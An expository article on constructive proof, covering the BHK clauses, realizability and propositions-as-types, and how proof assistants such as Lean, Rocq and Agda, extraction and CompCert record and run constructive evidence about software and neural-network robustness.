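# Constructive proofs about neural networks and software: what they require, how they are recorded and where they fail

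## What must a constructive proof contain?

A constructive proof supplies the evidence its statement calls for. If the statement is that some object exists, the proof produces the object or a method that is sure to find it. If the statement is that one of two things holds, the proof shows which. Most mathematics uses a looser standard, under which a classical proof may establish that something exists by showing that its absence would lead to a contradiction, without identifying it. The stricter standard came out of an early twentieth-century dispute over the foundations of mathematics, in which the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer led the opposition to classical methods. Computer scientists later took it up because a constructive proof contains, at least in principle, an algorithm. This also makes it relevant to neural networks and ordinary software. Someone deciding whether to trust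 a program usually wants the failing input itself or an argument that covers every input, and has little use for a proof that merely shows one or the other must exist.

A favourite illustration appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*. The claim is that two irrational numbers a and b exist for which a^b is rational. Classically, consider √2 raised to the power √2. If that number is rational, take a and b both to be √2. If it is irrational, take it as a and take √2 as b, and a^b comes to 2. Either way the pair exists, and a reader who accepts every step still cannot name it. A constructive proof names one: a = √2 and b = log₂9, for which a^b = 3. (Number theorists do know that √2 to the power √2 is irrational, but by a much deeper theorem, and nothing in the classical argument depends on it.)

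### The six clauses

The BHK interpretation, named after Brouwer, Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov, is the usual account of what a constructive proof must contain. It defines what counts as a proof for each form a statement can take. The clauses below follow the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* (2008), and each has an example from whole-number arithmetic.

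- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B. For "8 is even and 9 is a square", write 8 = 2 × 4 and 9 = 3 × 3.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with an indication of which. For "91 is prime or 91 is composite", choose the second and write 91 = 7 × 13.
- A proof of "A implies B" is a construction that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For "if n is even, then n² is even", a proof of the first part is a number k with n = 2k, and the construction returns 2k², since n² = 2 × 2k². Given 3 as the proof that 6 is even, it returns 18 as the proof that 36 is.
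- A proof of "not A" is a construction that would turn any proof of A into a contradiction such as 0 = 1, which itself has no proof. For "7 is not even", suppose someone offers a k with 7 = 2k. If k is 3 or less, then 7 is at most 6; if k is 4 or more, then 7 is at least 8.
- A proof of "for all x, A(x)" is a construction that takes any x in the intended range and returns a proof of A(x). For "every whole number has a prime above it", take n, compute n! + 1, and return its smallest divisor greater than 1. For n = 4 that means 25, and the answer is 5.
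- A proof of "there exists an x with A(x)" is a particular x, the witness, together with a proof of A(x). For "some number is a sum of two positive cubes in two ways", the witness is 1729, with 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³ as the check.

The six clauses give "or" and "there exists" stronger meanings than they have in classical logic. Classically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, "A or B" is equivalent to "not both not-A and not-B", and "some x has the property" is equivalent to "not every x lacks it". These equivalences fail under the six clauses. For example, a refutation of "every x lacks it" is a construction that ends in a contradiction, and it need not identify an x that has the property. The mathematician Hermann Weyl complained that pure existence proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". The American logician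 Stephen Kleene's *On the interpretation of intuitionistic number theory* (1946) describes an existence statement as an incomplete communication, short for a longer one that would give the number or a method for getting it.

### Excluded middle, and what a procedure can decide

Excluded middle is the principle that every statement is either true or false, whether or not anyone can tell which. Under the clauses for "or" and "not", it becomes the much stronger claim that there is a method which takes any statement A and returns either a proof or a refutation of it. Nobody has such a method. Brouwer drew this conclusion in 1908, a year after he had accepted the principle in his dissertation. His examples were questions about the decimal expansion of π that nobody could then answer, such as whether some digit occurs more often than any other.

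An example of this sort works only until somebody solves the problem it relies on. In the 1920s Brouwer developed a way to build such examples that depends only on the form of the unsolved problem, so when somebody solves one problem, another of the same form can replace it and the argument still holds.

None of this refutes excluded middle, and Brouwer saw that it cannot be refuted for any single statement. Suppose someone had a refutation of "A or not A". Any proof of A would also prove "A or not A", contradicting the refutation, and this would give a proof of "not A". But a proof of "not A" also proves "A or not A", which again contradicts the refutation, so no such refutation can exist. A constructive mathematician who declines to use excluded middle is therefore not claiming that some statements are neither true nor false.

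Many particular cases of excluded middle have constructive proofs. For example, every whole number above 1 is prime or composite, because trial division always finishes and gives the right answer. Logicians call a property decidable when such a procedure exists for it. Brouwer identified a broad class of these cases, questions about whether a finite construction is possible within a finite domain. There are finitely many attempts to make, and each succeeds or fails after finitely many steps. He thought that people believed excluded middle held in general because they had carried over a habit from these finite cases to infinite ones, where nothing supports it.

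Some undecidable properties are still semi-decidable, which means that a procedure stops and answers "yes" if the property holds, but may run forever if it does not. The standard example is whether a computer program ever halts. Running the program will confirm that it halts if it does, but a program that is still running may or may not halt later, and no procedure can decide which in every case. Suppose a program D could tell, for every program, whether that program halts when given its own text as input. Then a programmer could write a program C that asks D about its input and does the opposite, looping forever if D answers "halts" and halting if D answers "runs forever". Given its own text, C would halt exactly when it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.

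### A classifier and its specification

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. "Feedforward" means that there are no loops, so the calculation always finishes after a number of steps known in advance. A network is a classifier if its outputs are scores for a set of labels and the label with the best score is chosen.

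A training procedure repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights until the network does well on a set of examples. Proof is interesting here because nobody had a reason for choosing each of the millions of weights, whereas a programmer has a reason for each line of an ordinary program.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve for now. It takes one number x and has two ReLU units, and its score is

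ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5.

It gives label A when the score is positive and label B otherwise. At x = 1 the score is 0.5, so the label is A.

A proof about a network requires a specification, a formal statement of what the network must do. Nobody has a formal definition of what makes an image a picture of a cat, so for image classifiers researchers often specify a more limited property called robustness, which requires every input within a stated distance of a given input to receive the same label. For example, a change too small for a person to notice should not change the label of a stop sign. An input that violates the specification is a counterexample.

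A constructive proof is evidence only for the formal statement it proves. A proof that a network is robust doesn't show that it is correct, because robustness is a much weaker requirement. A network that gives the same wrong label throughout a region is robust there, and a constructive proof of its robustness would be valid.

### Three statements about a classifier

The statement "every input in this region gets label A", where the region is all fractions within 0.4 of 1, combines "for all" with "implies". A proof is therefore a construction that takes any fraction x, together with evidence that x lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and returns evidence that the score is positive. One such construction compares x with 1. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero and the score is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x is more than 1, the score is x − 2(x − 1) − 0.5 = 1.5 − x, which is also at least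 0.1. This works because a procedure can always compare two fractions. No procedure can always tell whether two arbitrary real numbers are equal, so the argument for real numbers needs more care.

Testing does not produce this kind of evidence. If ten thousand runs in the region all end in A, they prove that result only for the inputs tested.

A constructive proof that "some input in this region gets another label" must include such an input, because the clause for "there exists" requires a witness. If the region is widened to everything within 0.6 of 1, then 0.4 is a witness. It lies in the region, and its score is −0.1, so the network labels it B. Anyone can check this by running the network once, without trusting whoever found the input or knowing how they found it.

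If an analyst shows that a network's average score over some region is negative, then the scores there cannot all be positive, so the network cannot label every input A. This argument is sound, but it doesn't identify an input that fails to get A. If the region contains finitely many inputs, the analyst is certain to find one by trying them all. If it contains infinitely many, the step from "the search cannot fail" to "the search succeeds" is known as Markov's principle, and constructive mathematicians disagree about it.

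In classical mathematics, "the network is robust here or has a counterexample" is an instance of excluded middle, so it is true of every network and can be asserted without examining the network. A constructive proof of it must contain either a method like the one for the first statement or a witness like 0.4. If the claim covers every network of some kind and every region, then by the "for all" clause its proof is a program that takes a network and a region and returns one or the other. Engineers call such a program a complete verifier, and it is a substantial piece of software.

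For ReLU networks with fractional weights and box-shaped regions, the general claim has a constructive proof. Each ReLU unit either passes its total on or outputs zero. For each pattern of which units do which, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can settle exactly whether that formula gives the wrong label anywhere in the corresponding part of the region. The number of patterns is finite, so all of them can be checked in principle. Two units allow at most 4 patterns, but 300 units allow up to 2^300, or roughly 2 × 10^90.

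Even when there are only finitely many cases to check, having a method is different from having an answer. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels contains 784 numbers, each normally a whole number from 0 to 255. If each pixel may change by up to 8 levels in either direction, there are up to 17^784 possible images, more than 10^964. Checking them one by one would eventually establish whether the network is robust in this region, so the question is decidable. In a 1951 lecture, Brouwer treated a statement with a known decision procedure as no different from one already decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an idealization that intuitionistic mathematics permits. The idealization is harmless in the philosophy of mathematics, but it ignores most of the difficulty for anyone who has to approve a network this year. The BHK clauses don't address that difficulty either,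 because they set no limit on running time.

### Where the clauses came from

Brouwer supplied the outlook and, by most accounts, left others to write it out. His student Heyting wrote to the mathematician Hans Freudenthal in October 1930 that "a implies b" should mean having a construction that derives a proof of b from every proof of a, and he published this in 1934. In a 1932 paper, Kolmogorov read the formulas of the same logic as problems to solve. "A or B" is the problem of solving at least one of the two, and "A implies B" is the problem of reducing B to A. The Dutch logician Anne Troelstra coined the label "BHK" in 1977. His K stood for Georg Kreisel, but by 1990 he had reassigned it to Kolmogorov.

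Almost every part of the label "BHK" (Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov) has its critics. The nLab's *BHK interpretation*, an entry in a reference wiki for mathematicians, suggests dropping the B because Brouwer never formulated any such clauses and opposed formalism all his life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does find the clause for "implies" at work in proofs Brouwer gave in the 1920s. It objects instead to the K, because Kolmogorov stipulated that a problem resting on an impossible assumption counts as solved, and Brouwer's conception of logic does not allow stipulations. Melikhov (2025), in *A joint logic of problems and propositions*, objects to combining Kolmogorov's logic of problems with Heyting's logic of provability. In his view they are two different explanations, neither of which reduces to the other, and the literature has long conflated them. However, Kolmogorov presented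 the difference as largely one of terminology in a 1931 letter to Heyting, and Heyting later declared the two explanations equivalent.

Most of this is about credit, but one issue, what each man meant by a method, matters logically.

### What counts as a construction?

The clauses use the word "construction" without defining it. Dean and Kurokawa (2016), in *Kreisel's Theory of Constructions, the Kreisel-Goodman Paradox, and the Second Clause*, note that "proof" and "construction" are conventionally taken as primitive here, and that neither word refers to derivations in any particular formal system. This matters because, as Troelstra and Dirk van Dalen pointed out in their 1988 textbook, a sufficiently relaxed reading of "construction" makes the six clauses justify all of classical logic.

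Suppose a construction can be any function in the sense of set theory, whether or not anyone can compute it. For any statement A, the set of its proofs either has a member or is empty. If it has a member, that member proves A. If it is empty, the function with an empty domain maps it to the set of proofs of a contradiction, and by the clause for "not" this function proves "not A". So "A or not A" always has a proof. This is the law of excluded middle, which the word "construction" was supposed to keep out.

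Melikhov (2015), in *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic*, accuses the constructive tradition of hiding this problem, and thinks Kolmogorov had the solution from the start. For Kolmogorov, a general method is a finite sequence of steps known before anyone picks a particular case. Asserting excluded middle as a law then requires a single such method that works for every problem. The set-theoretic argument provides no such method, because it depends on whether a set is empty and includes no way to find out.

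Kleene made the idea exact with recursive realizability. Computable functions replace constructions, and whole numbers replace proofs, since a whole number can encode a program or a pair of other numbers. Troelstra's *Kleene's Realizability* gives the clauses for arithmetic, which correspond to the six above. Any number realizes a true equation, and none realizes a false one. A number realizes "A or B" if it encodes a pair whose first member, 0 or 1, indicates A or B and whose second member realizes the one indicated. It realizes "there exists an x with A(x)" if it encodes a pair consisting of a witness and a realizer of A for that witness. For example, a realizer of "some number squared is 49" encodes a pair whose first member is 7. A number realizes "A implies B" if it encodes a program that turns every realizer of A into a realizer of B, and "for all x, A(x)" if it encodes a program that,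 given any x, halts and outputs a realizer of A(x).

Under this definition, whenever Heyting arithmetic, the standard constructive theory of the whole numbers, proves a statement without free variables, some particular number realizes that statement. One finds the number by working through the proof step by step, so a computer can run a constructive proof in arithmetic.

Kleene's realizability makes the BHK clauses exact, but it also goes beyond them. Take the statement "for every program, either it halts on its own text or it never does". A realizer would have to be a program that decides halting, and no such program exists. So the statement has no realizer, although classical arithmetic proves it, and by the clause for "not" every number realizes its negation. This does not conflict with Brouwer's observation that no single case of excluded middle is refutable, because the rejected claim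 is that one program handles all the cases. Realizability also validates a form of Church's thesis, which says that whenever for all x there is a y, some program computes such a y from x. Heyting arithmetic cannot prove this, and someone could accept all six BHK clauses and still hold that there are constructions no computer can carry out. For statements about software, the restriction to computable methods seems a minor limitation, since a method that no program can follow would be of little use there.

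### Must the proof show that its construction works?

Realizers give little information about "for all" statements. Melikhov illustrates the problem with Fermat's last theorem, that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. One can easily write a program that takes any such x, y, z and n, computes both sides and confirms that they differ. If the theorem is true, this program returns correct evidence every time, so by the bare clause for "for all" it is already a proof of the theorem. Yet mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove the theorem, and all the difficulty lay in showing that the program never fails.

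Robustness behaves the same way. If the network is robust on the region, the method "run the network on x and look at the label" returns, for every x in the region, conclusive evidence that x gets label A. Without some further requirement, then, every robust network comes with a proof of its own robustness. Realizability is more lenient still. Any number realizes a true equation, so a program that ignores its input and always returns the same answer realizes the robustness of every robust network. A realizer for "there is a counterexample", by contrast, must include the counterexample.

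In the 1960s Kreisel proposed a further requirement. A proof of "A implies B" must include both a construction that turns proofs of A into proofs of B and a proof that the construction does so. He added the same requirement for "not" and "for all". Dean and Kurokawa trace the motive to a worry of Kurt Gödel's. The original clauses refer to "any proof" of A, and the totality of all constructive proofs is vague. Checking a construction on its own would mean surveying all of those proofs. If the construction comes with a proof that it works, there is some hope that whether p proves A is always decidable, and that one can recognize a proof on seeing it.

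The rider, known as the second clause, appeared in textbooks for about a decade but had largely dropped out of them by the mid-1980s. Jean-Yves Girard thought it settled nothing. Dag Prawitz objected that it starts an infinite regress, presumably because the correctness of the added proof could also be questioned. Michael Beeson said that it makes it impossible to explain proofs of complicated statements in terms of proofs of simpler ones, because the added proof may be of any complexity. Scott Weinstein also blamed the clause for the inconsistency of the naive form of Kreisel's formal theory of constructions. Dean and Kurokawa reconstruct the contradiction and find that its derivation never uses the clause. They attribute it instead to combining the principle that whatever has a proof is true with the principle that whatever the theory derives has a proof that can be represented in the theory.

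Prawitz's and Beeson's objections are harder to dismiss. But they are objections to putting the verification inside the proof, and the Fermat example shows that the verification is still needed somewhere. Beeson describes an extreme position that deletes the verification clause, so that a proof need contain only what a computer requires to verify the computational facts. That is enough for "this input is a counterexample", but not for "every input in this region gets label A", because the computer needs only the network to check each input, and the network alone doesn't show that every input gets that label.

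In the type theory of the logician Per Martin-Löf, each statement is a type and its proofs are the members of that type. A construction does not contain a proof of its own correctness. Instead, one judges separately, by following fixed rules, that the construction proves the statement. This avoids an infinite regress of proofs, because a judgement is not a further statement that needs a proof object. The rules are definite enough for a machine to apply. Running the network and looking at the result is not a proof of robustness under these rules, because they require a derivation that covers an arbitrary input x before anyone runs the network.

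## How do proof assistants record constructive evidence?

Rocq, Agda and Lean are both programming languages and proof assistants, and they implement Martin-Löf's idea of statements as types. A proof is a term (an expression in the language) whose type is the statement it proves. The kernel therefore checks a proof with the same code that it uses to check the types in a program.

Logicians call this arrangement propositions as types, and it turns each BHK clause into an ordinary programming construct. A proof of "A and B" is a pair. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one side with a tag, left or right, showing which. A proof of "A implies B" is a function from A to B, and a proof of "not A" is a function from A to a type that has no members. The quantifiers need dependent types, which are types that depend on values, such as the type of lists of length n. A proof of "for all x, A(x)" is a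 function whose result type, A(x), varies with the argument x. A proof of "there exists an x with A(x)" is a pair made up of a witness x and a value of type A(x), which is evidence about that particular x.

For the small classifier from the previous section, the statement "Some fraction within 0.6 of 1 does not get label A" is a type whose members are pairs. One member is 0.4 together with a proof that 0.4 is within 0.6 of 1 and has a score of zero or less. The statement "Every fraction from 0.6 to 1.4 gets label A" is a type whose members are functions. Each function takes a fraction x, a proof that x is at least 0.6 and a proof that x is at most 1.4, and returns a proof that the score at x is positive.

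Proof by induction also has a counterpart in programs, recursion. *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline* (Dima, 2025) gives a function that takes numbers a and k and a proof that a is positive, and returns a^k with a proof that the result is positive. If k is 0, the function returns 1 and the library's proof that 1 is positive. Otherwise it calls itself on k − 1 to get a number m and a proof that m is positive, then returns a × m with a proof that a product of positive numbers is positive. Removing the proofs leaves the usual recursive program for powers, and the proofs themselves form the usual induction on k.

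### From Curry to Martin-Löf

Haskell Curry noticed the first part of the correspondence in 1934. The function that takes x, then takes y, and returns x has type A → (B → A). If the arrows are read as "implies", this type is an axiom of the logic of implication. The types of the other basic functions in Curry's system also matched axioms. William Howard extended the correspondence to the other connectives and to the quantifiers in a 1969 manuscript, which circulated privately until it was published in 1980. N. G. de Bruijn independently arrived at a similar idea, and from 1967 he built Automath, a language in which a computer could check mathematical proofs.

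The Curry-Howard correspondence linked a logic and a programming language that already existed separately. From 1971 on, Martin-Löf designed a single theory to be both. Girard showed that the first version, which had a type of all types, was inconsistent, so current systems arrange their types in levels. Agda stays close to Martin-Löf's theory. Rocq and Lean use theories derived from the Calculus of Constructions, a related theory that Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet developed in the 1980s. It keeps propositions separate from data.

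### A function whose type is its specification

Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the language's reference manual, has a good small example, a function called `nextOdd`. It takes a whole number k and returns k if k is odd and k + 1 if it is even. A conventional language would give it the type "number to number", which fits countless other functions as well. In Lean the type of its result is

`{ n : Nat // n % 2 = 1 ∧ (n = k ∨ n = k + 1) }`

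The part before the double slash specifies the data, a natural number n. The part after it is the proposition that n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2 and equals either k or k + 1. A member of this type is a number paired with a proof that it satisfies the proposition, so the function is a constructive proof that such an n exists for every k.

The programmer writes the two parts separately. The first is the computation:

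`if k % 2 = 1 then k else k + 1`

The second is a proof that this number has the property, with one case for each branch. If k has remainder 1, the number is k, which has remainder 1 by assumption, and the left side of the "or" holds because k = k. Otherwise k has remainder 0, so the number is k + 1, which has remainder 1, and the right side holds because k + 1 = k + 1. For k = 4, the function returns 5 with a proof that uses the right side, and for k = 5 it returns 5 with a proof that uses the left.

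If the programmer had mistakenly written k + 1 in both branches, the proof for odd k would have to show that k + 1 is also odd. No term has that type, so Lean would reject the definition. Lean catches only errors that violate the specification. Here exactly one n satisfies the specification for each k, so a function of this type can't return a wrong answer. If the specification required only `n % 2 = 1`, Lean would accept a function that always returned 1.

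Once the kernel has accepted the definition, the compiler discards the proof, a step known as proof erasure. The compiled `nextOdd` takes a number and returns a number, as it would in any other language. Erasure is safe because, as Dima explains, the type system does not let any computed value depend on which proof someone supplied. But erasure also discards the proof's indication of which side of an "or" holds, which the BHK clause for "or" requires. The running program returns only the number 5 whether the input is 4 or 5, so if a caller needs to know which case occurred, the function must return that as data.

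### Booleans, propositions and data types

The condition in that `if`, `k % 2 = 1`, is an equation, which Lean treats as a proposition rather than a Boolean. A Boolean is either true or false, and a program can compute it and branch on the result. A proposition is a type whose members are proofs, and a program cannot branch on a proposition alone, because there may be no procedure for finding out whether it has a member.

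Lean and Rocq put propositions in a universe called Prop and data types, such as numbers and lists, in other universes. In effect this gives them two versions of "there exists" and two of "or". Lean's `∃` belongs to Prop, so other proofs can extract the witness from a proof of an existence statement, but programs cannot. The subtype `{x // p x}` is the data version, and programs can use its witness too. *Axioms and Computation*, a chapter of an online Lean textbook, explains that "p or not p" is likewise a proposition, useful only for proving other propositions. Its data version is `Decidable p`, whose members are either the tag "true" with a proof of p or the tag "false" with a proof of "not p". The tag remains in the compiled program.

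Lean accepts the `if` in `nextOdd` because its library contains a procedure that compares any two natural numbers and returns a member of `Decidable`. Rocq's equivalent of `Decidable` is `sumbool`. The notes *Extraction erases Props* recommend `sumbool` over plain Booleans because it provides a yes or no for use in computation, along with the reason for that answer for use in proofs.

To compile a conditional, a proof assistant needs a record of which propositions are decidable, with a decision procedure for each. "The score at this fraction is positive" is decidable by arithmetic. "Every fraction in this region gets label A" covers infinitely many inputs, so Lean will reject a program that deploys the network if the statement holds and retrains it otherwise, unless it is given a decision procedure such as the complete verifier of the previous section. The compiler for Vehicle, a language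 for specifying networks, has to distinguish Booleans from propositions for the same reason.

### What classical steps leave behind

Lean's core rules are constructive, but most people who use Lean want classical mathematics, and the standard library adds three axioms to provide it.

Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The quotient axiom, `Quot.sound`, makes related objects equal in a new type built from the old one. For example, numbers with the same remainder on division by 7 can be made equal this way. The axiom also implies function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. The third axiom, choice, takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns a member.

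In Martin-Löf's type theory, a proof of existence is a pair whose first part is the witness, so obtaining the witness requires no axiom. In Lean, a proof of existence in Prop provides no witness that can be used as data. Lean's axiom of choice is powerful because it produces one anyway.

Together, the three axioms imply excluded middle, by an argument known as Diaconescu's theorem. Let p be any statement. Say that a proposition x has property U if x is True or p holds, and property V if x is False or p holds. True has property U and False has property V, so choice can pick some u with property U and some v with property V. By the definitions, either p holds, or u is True and v is False, in which case u and v differ. If p holds, every proposition has both properties, so U and V are the same property by extensionality. Choice is a function, so it then picks the same proposition for both, and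 u = v. Therefore, if u and v differ, p is false. Either way, we have proved "p or not p" without using any information about p.

Choice can also create data. Lean's library uses it to define an operator, epsilon, that takes a property and returns an object with that property if there is one. For the property "lies in the region and does not get label A", the result is provably a counterexample if the network has one. This definition takes one line and covers any classifier, but it cannot be run to find the counterexample. Lean requires the author to mark it `noncomputable`, along with any other function that uses it to produce data.

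The mark applies to definitions that people might expect to run. For theorems, the evidence is in the axioms. Lean's command `#print axioms`, followed by a name, lists every axiom on which a definition or theorem depends, including those from other theorems it uses. A function that adds 3 to a number depends on none, while the theorem of excluded middle depends on choice, among others. If the author has filled a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, the list includes an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. If a proof hands a long calculation to the compiler, such as checking that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500, the list shows that the proof relies on the whole compiler as well as the kernel. A project can also have Lean report an error if an update to someone else's library changes the list.

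The list for `nextOdd` contains all three standard axioms, even though the argument given above splits only on a remainder that anyone can compute. The axioms come from library theorems used by the automated tactic (a program that builds proofs) that wrote the proof in the manual. The list describes only that proof, and a theorem may have another proof that needs no axioms. A reader can therefore trust an empty list as evidence that a result is constructive, but a long list may reflect only the author's choice of tools.

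### Why the program still runs

`nextOdd` depends on three axioms, but it is not marked `noncomputable`, and Lean compiles and runs it. The axioms occur only in the proof that the result is odd, which the compiler discards.

Lean's kernel keeps proofs when it evaluates terms, so axioms can block the evaluation. The textbook chapter defines f(x) = x and g(x) = 0 + x, proves f = g by function extensionality, and then uses this equation to convert the number 0 from one type to an identical type. The kernel has no rule for computing with the axiom, so it stops at the conversion and never reaches the numeral 0. The compiled version ignores the conversion and returns 0. With classical axioms, Lean therefore loses an attractive feature of constructive type theory, that every complete expression for a number reduces to a numeral under the theory's own rules, but programs still run as before.

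If the axioms in a proof contradict each other, the kernel will accept a proof of any specification, so a program can run without errors and still violate the specification it was proved to meet.

### Four proof assistants compared

Isabelle/HOL uses classical logic, and its statements are terms of type `bool`. It guarantees proofs by allowing only the kernel to create theorems, so it normally doesn't keep a proof term to inspect later.

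| | Rocq | Agda | Lean | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement is | a type in Prop | an ordinary type | a type in Prop | a term of type `bool` |
| Excluded middle | optional axiom | optional postulate | theorem, from the library's axioms | part of the logic |
| How to audit assumptions | `Print Assumptions` lists them for each theorem | the `--safe` option rejects files with postulates | `#print axioms` lists them for each theorem | `thm_oracles` lists results accepted from outside tools |
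| How programs run | extraction to OCaml, Haskell or Scheme | compilation to Haskell or JavaScript | its own compiler, by way of C | code generation from proved equations |

Agda's default is the closest to the BHK clauses. An existence proof is an ordinary pair whose witness stays available to programs, and the programmer can mark the parts that the compiler may erase. In Isabelle/HOL, any proof may use excluded middle, so what matters is whether a function has equations that the code generator can turn into a program. A function that returns a `bool` need not have such equations, because "7 is odd" and "every real number in this region gets label A" are both of type `bool`.

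Rocq and Lean record the difference between constructive and classical proofs most visibly. Rocq users begin with no axioms and import them one at a time, while Lean users mostly take the standard three for granted. In either system, looking for axioms outside the usual ones is probably the more useful habit for someone auditing a claim about software.

### Extraction in Rocq

Extraction turns a definition or proof in Rocq (formerly Coq) into source code in another language, which that language's compiler then compiles. According to Dima, the method goes back to Christine Paulin-Mohring's work in 1989 and Pierre Letouzey's in 2004. Rocq's manual illustrates it with the theorem that every number a has a quotient and a remainder when divided by any b greater than 0. From the proof, Rocq produces an OCaml function of two numbers. If b is at most a, the function subtracts b from a, divides the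 result by b in the same way, and adds one to the quotient. Otherwise the quotient is 0 and the remainder is a. For 173 divided by 15, it returns a quotient of 11 and a remainder of 8.

The theorem takes a proof that b is greater than 0 as its third argument, and extraction removes that argument from the OCaml code. Nobody can apply the theorem to b = 0 inside Rocq, because they would have to prove that 0 is greater than 0. The OCaml function accepts b = 0, but it then keeps subtracting 0 from a and never returns. The guarantee still holds when b is greater than 0, but nothing checks that condition after extraction.

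The Rocq manual distinguishes logical axioms, which belong to Prop, from informative axioms, which assert that some data or a function exists. Extraction drops logical axioms along with the proofs and prints a warning, because an inconsistent axiom can make the extracted code give wrong results or never stop. An informative axiom leaves a hole in the program, which the user is expected to fill by naming a piece of OCaml code. Rocq copies this text into the output without checking it. If the user supplies no code, extraction fails according to one passage of the manual, but according to another it inserts an exception labelled "AXIOM TO BE REALIZED".

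Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, show how unchecked OCaml code can undermine a sound proof. For example, a user can declare a natural number below 10 as an axiom and tell Rocq to extract it as the OCaml constant 11. Extraction erases the proof that the number is below 10, so nothing in OCaml rules out 11. A user can also declare a function as an axiom and implement it in OCaml with code that returns a counter and raises it by one at each call. It is provable in Rocq that two calls with the same argument give equal results, because this holds for every Rocq function, but in the extracted program the results differ. A mistake in the axiom itself is worse. Someone who types "below 0" instead of "below 10" has assumed a natural number that cannot exist, and can then prove anything. Monniaux and Boulmé's constructive remedy for this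 last mistake is to exhibit a number that meets the condition, such as 0 for "below 10", before assuming that one exists.

### CompCert and its axioms

The best-known product of extraction is CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C. Version 3.16, which CompCert (2025) documents, generates code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Its developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq's own language and proved it correct there. The theorem is that if the compiler succeeds on a program that does nothing C leaves undefined, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

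The proof of that theorem is classical. CompCert's *Module Axioms* imports function extensionality and assumes proof irrelevance, the principle that any two proofs of a statement are equal. Monniaux and Boulmé found in 2022 that other parts of the development import excluded middle. They point out that proof irrelevance follows from excluded middle, so it doesn't need to be assumed separately. Logicians have built a model in set theory which shows that the three axioms together introduce no contradiction. All three are logical axioms, so they leave no unimplemented parts in the extracted compiler.

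CompCert also has informative axioms, each standing for an algorithm written directly in OCaml for speed. One stands for the register allocator, which decides which of a program's values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. CompCert includes no assumption that these algorithms give correct answers. It treats their output as suggestions, which verified code may then check. Monniaux and Boulmé noticed a remaining gap. In Rocq's logic, a function called twice with the same argument gives the same result, but the allocator keeps some internal state that might break this rule. They think this is unlikely ever to make CompCert go wrong, but admit that this is not obvious.

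Rocq also requires a proof that every function terminates, which would be hard to write for some of CompCert's searches. CompCert instead limits these searches to 10^12 steps and returns an error if one reaches the limit. This satisfies the constructive requirement but has no practical benefit for users, who would not wait that long.

### Can one prove that extraction is correct?

All of this depends on the extraction program being correct. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extraction bug that had made CompCert produce wrong code, but they noted that CompCert may be the only large project that uses extraction, so extraction has had little testing elsewhere.

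*Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau, 2024) presents a new extraction program that was written and proved correct inside Rocq. Because OCaml has no formal definition, the program translates Rocq code into Malfunction, an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler that does have one. Arends's slides, *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq* (2025), give the main theorem. Suppose a Rocq program produces first-order data, such as a Boolean or a list of numbers with no functions inside, and Rocq's rules reduce it to a value v that they cannot reduce further. Then the translated program evaluates to the translation of v. A second theorem guarantees that other OCaml code of the right type can safely call translated functions that take and return first-order data.

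Functions that take other functions as arguments have no such guarantee, and Arends's slides include an example that crashes. A Rocq program takes a function f that returns a Boolean, and calls it twice. It uses one answer to decide whether to build a function or the number 0, and the other to decide whether to treat the result as a function. In Rocq the two answers always agree, so the program has a valid type. But if an OCaml programmer passes in an f that returns false the first time and true the second, the extracted program builds the number 0, tries to call it as a function, and crashes with a memory error. According to the Rocq manual, users should never see such errors if they apply extracted functions to arguments of the right shape. This example shows that an argument can have the correct OCaml type and still not have the right shape.

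The developers' announcement, *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, also limits the guarantee to programs free of axioms. This condition matters more for CompCert, which falls outside the guarantee because it declares its OCaml algorithms as axioms. An earlier project plan in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, included proving erasure correct for programs that use axioms such as function extensionality and proof irrelevance, but this proof would still not cover the OCaml algorithms.

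The new extraction program is in regular release, and other proof assistants have begun to use it. Rocq (2026) lists a version for Rocq 9.1 under 13 March. The program's first stage erases types and proofs, leaving code in a small untyped language called lambda box. Agda now has a translator into lambda box, and Dima wrote one for Lean. On a small set of test programs, Lean code compiled this way ran about 2.5 times slower than code from Lean's own compiler, which optimizes memory use much more. *Peregrine* (2026) describes a project that joins these translators to others that lead from lambda box to C, Rust, OCaml and WebAssembly. Its members have already extracted working code from an Agda specification of a blockchain protocol. The Peregrine Project reports that the shared middle part is verified, along with some of the translators on either side, but a theorem covering the whole route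 from each proof assistant to each target language is still a goal.

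## How can one prove that a trained network has no counterexample?

If a ReLU network's weights are fractions and the specification is linear, a program can always determine whether the network has a counterexample and give evidence for either answer. A linear specification compares weighted sums of inputs and outputs with constants. Robustness on a box-shaped region is an example, because each input number lies between two limits and one label's score must exceed each of the others.

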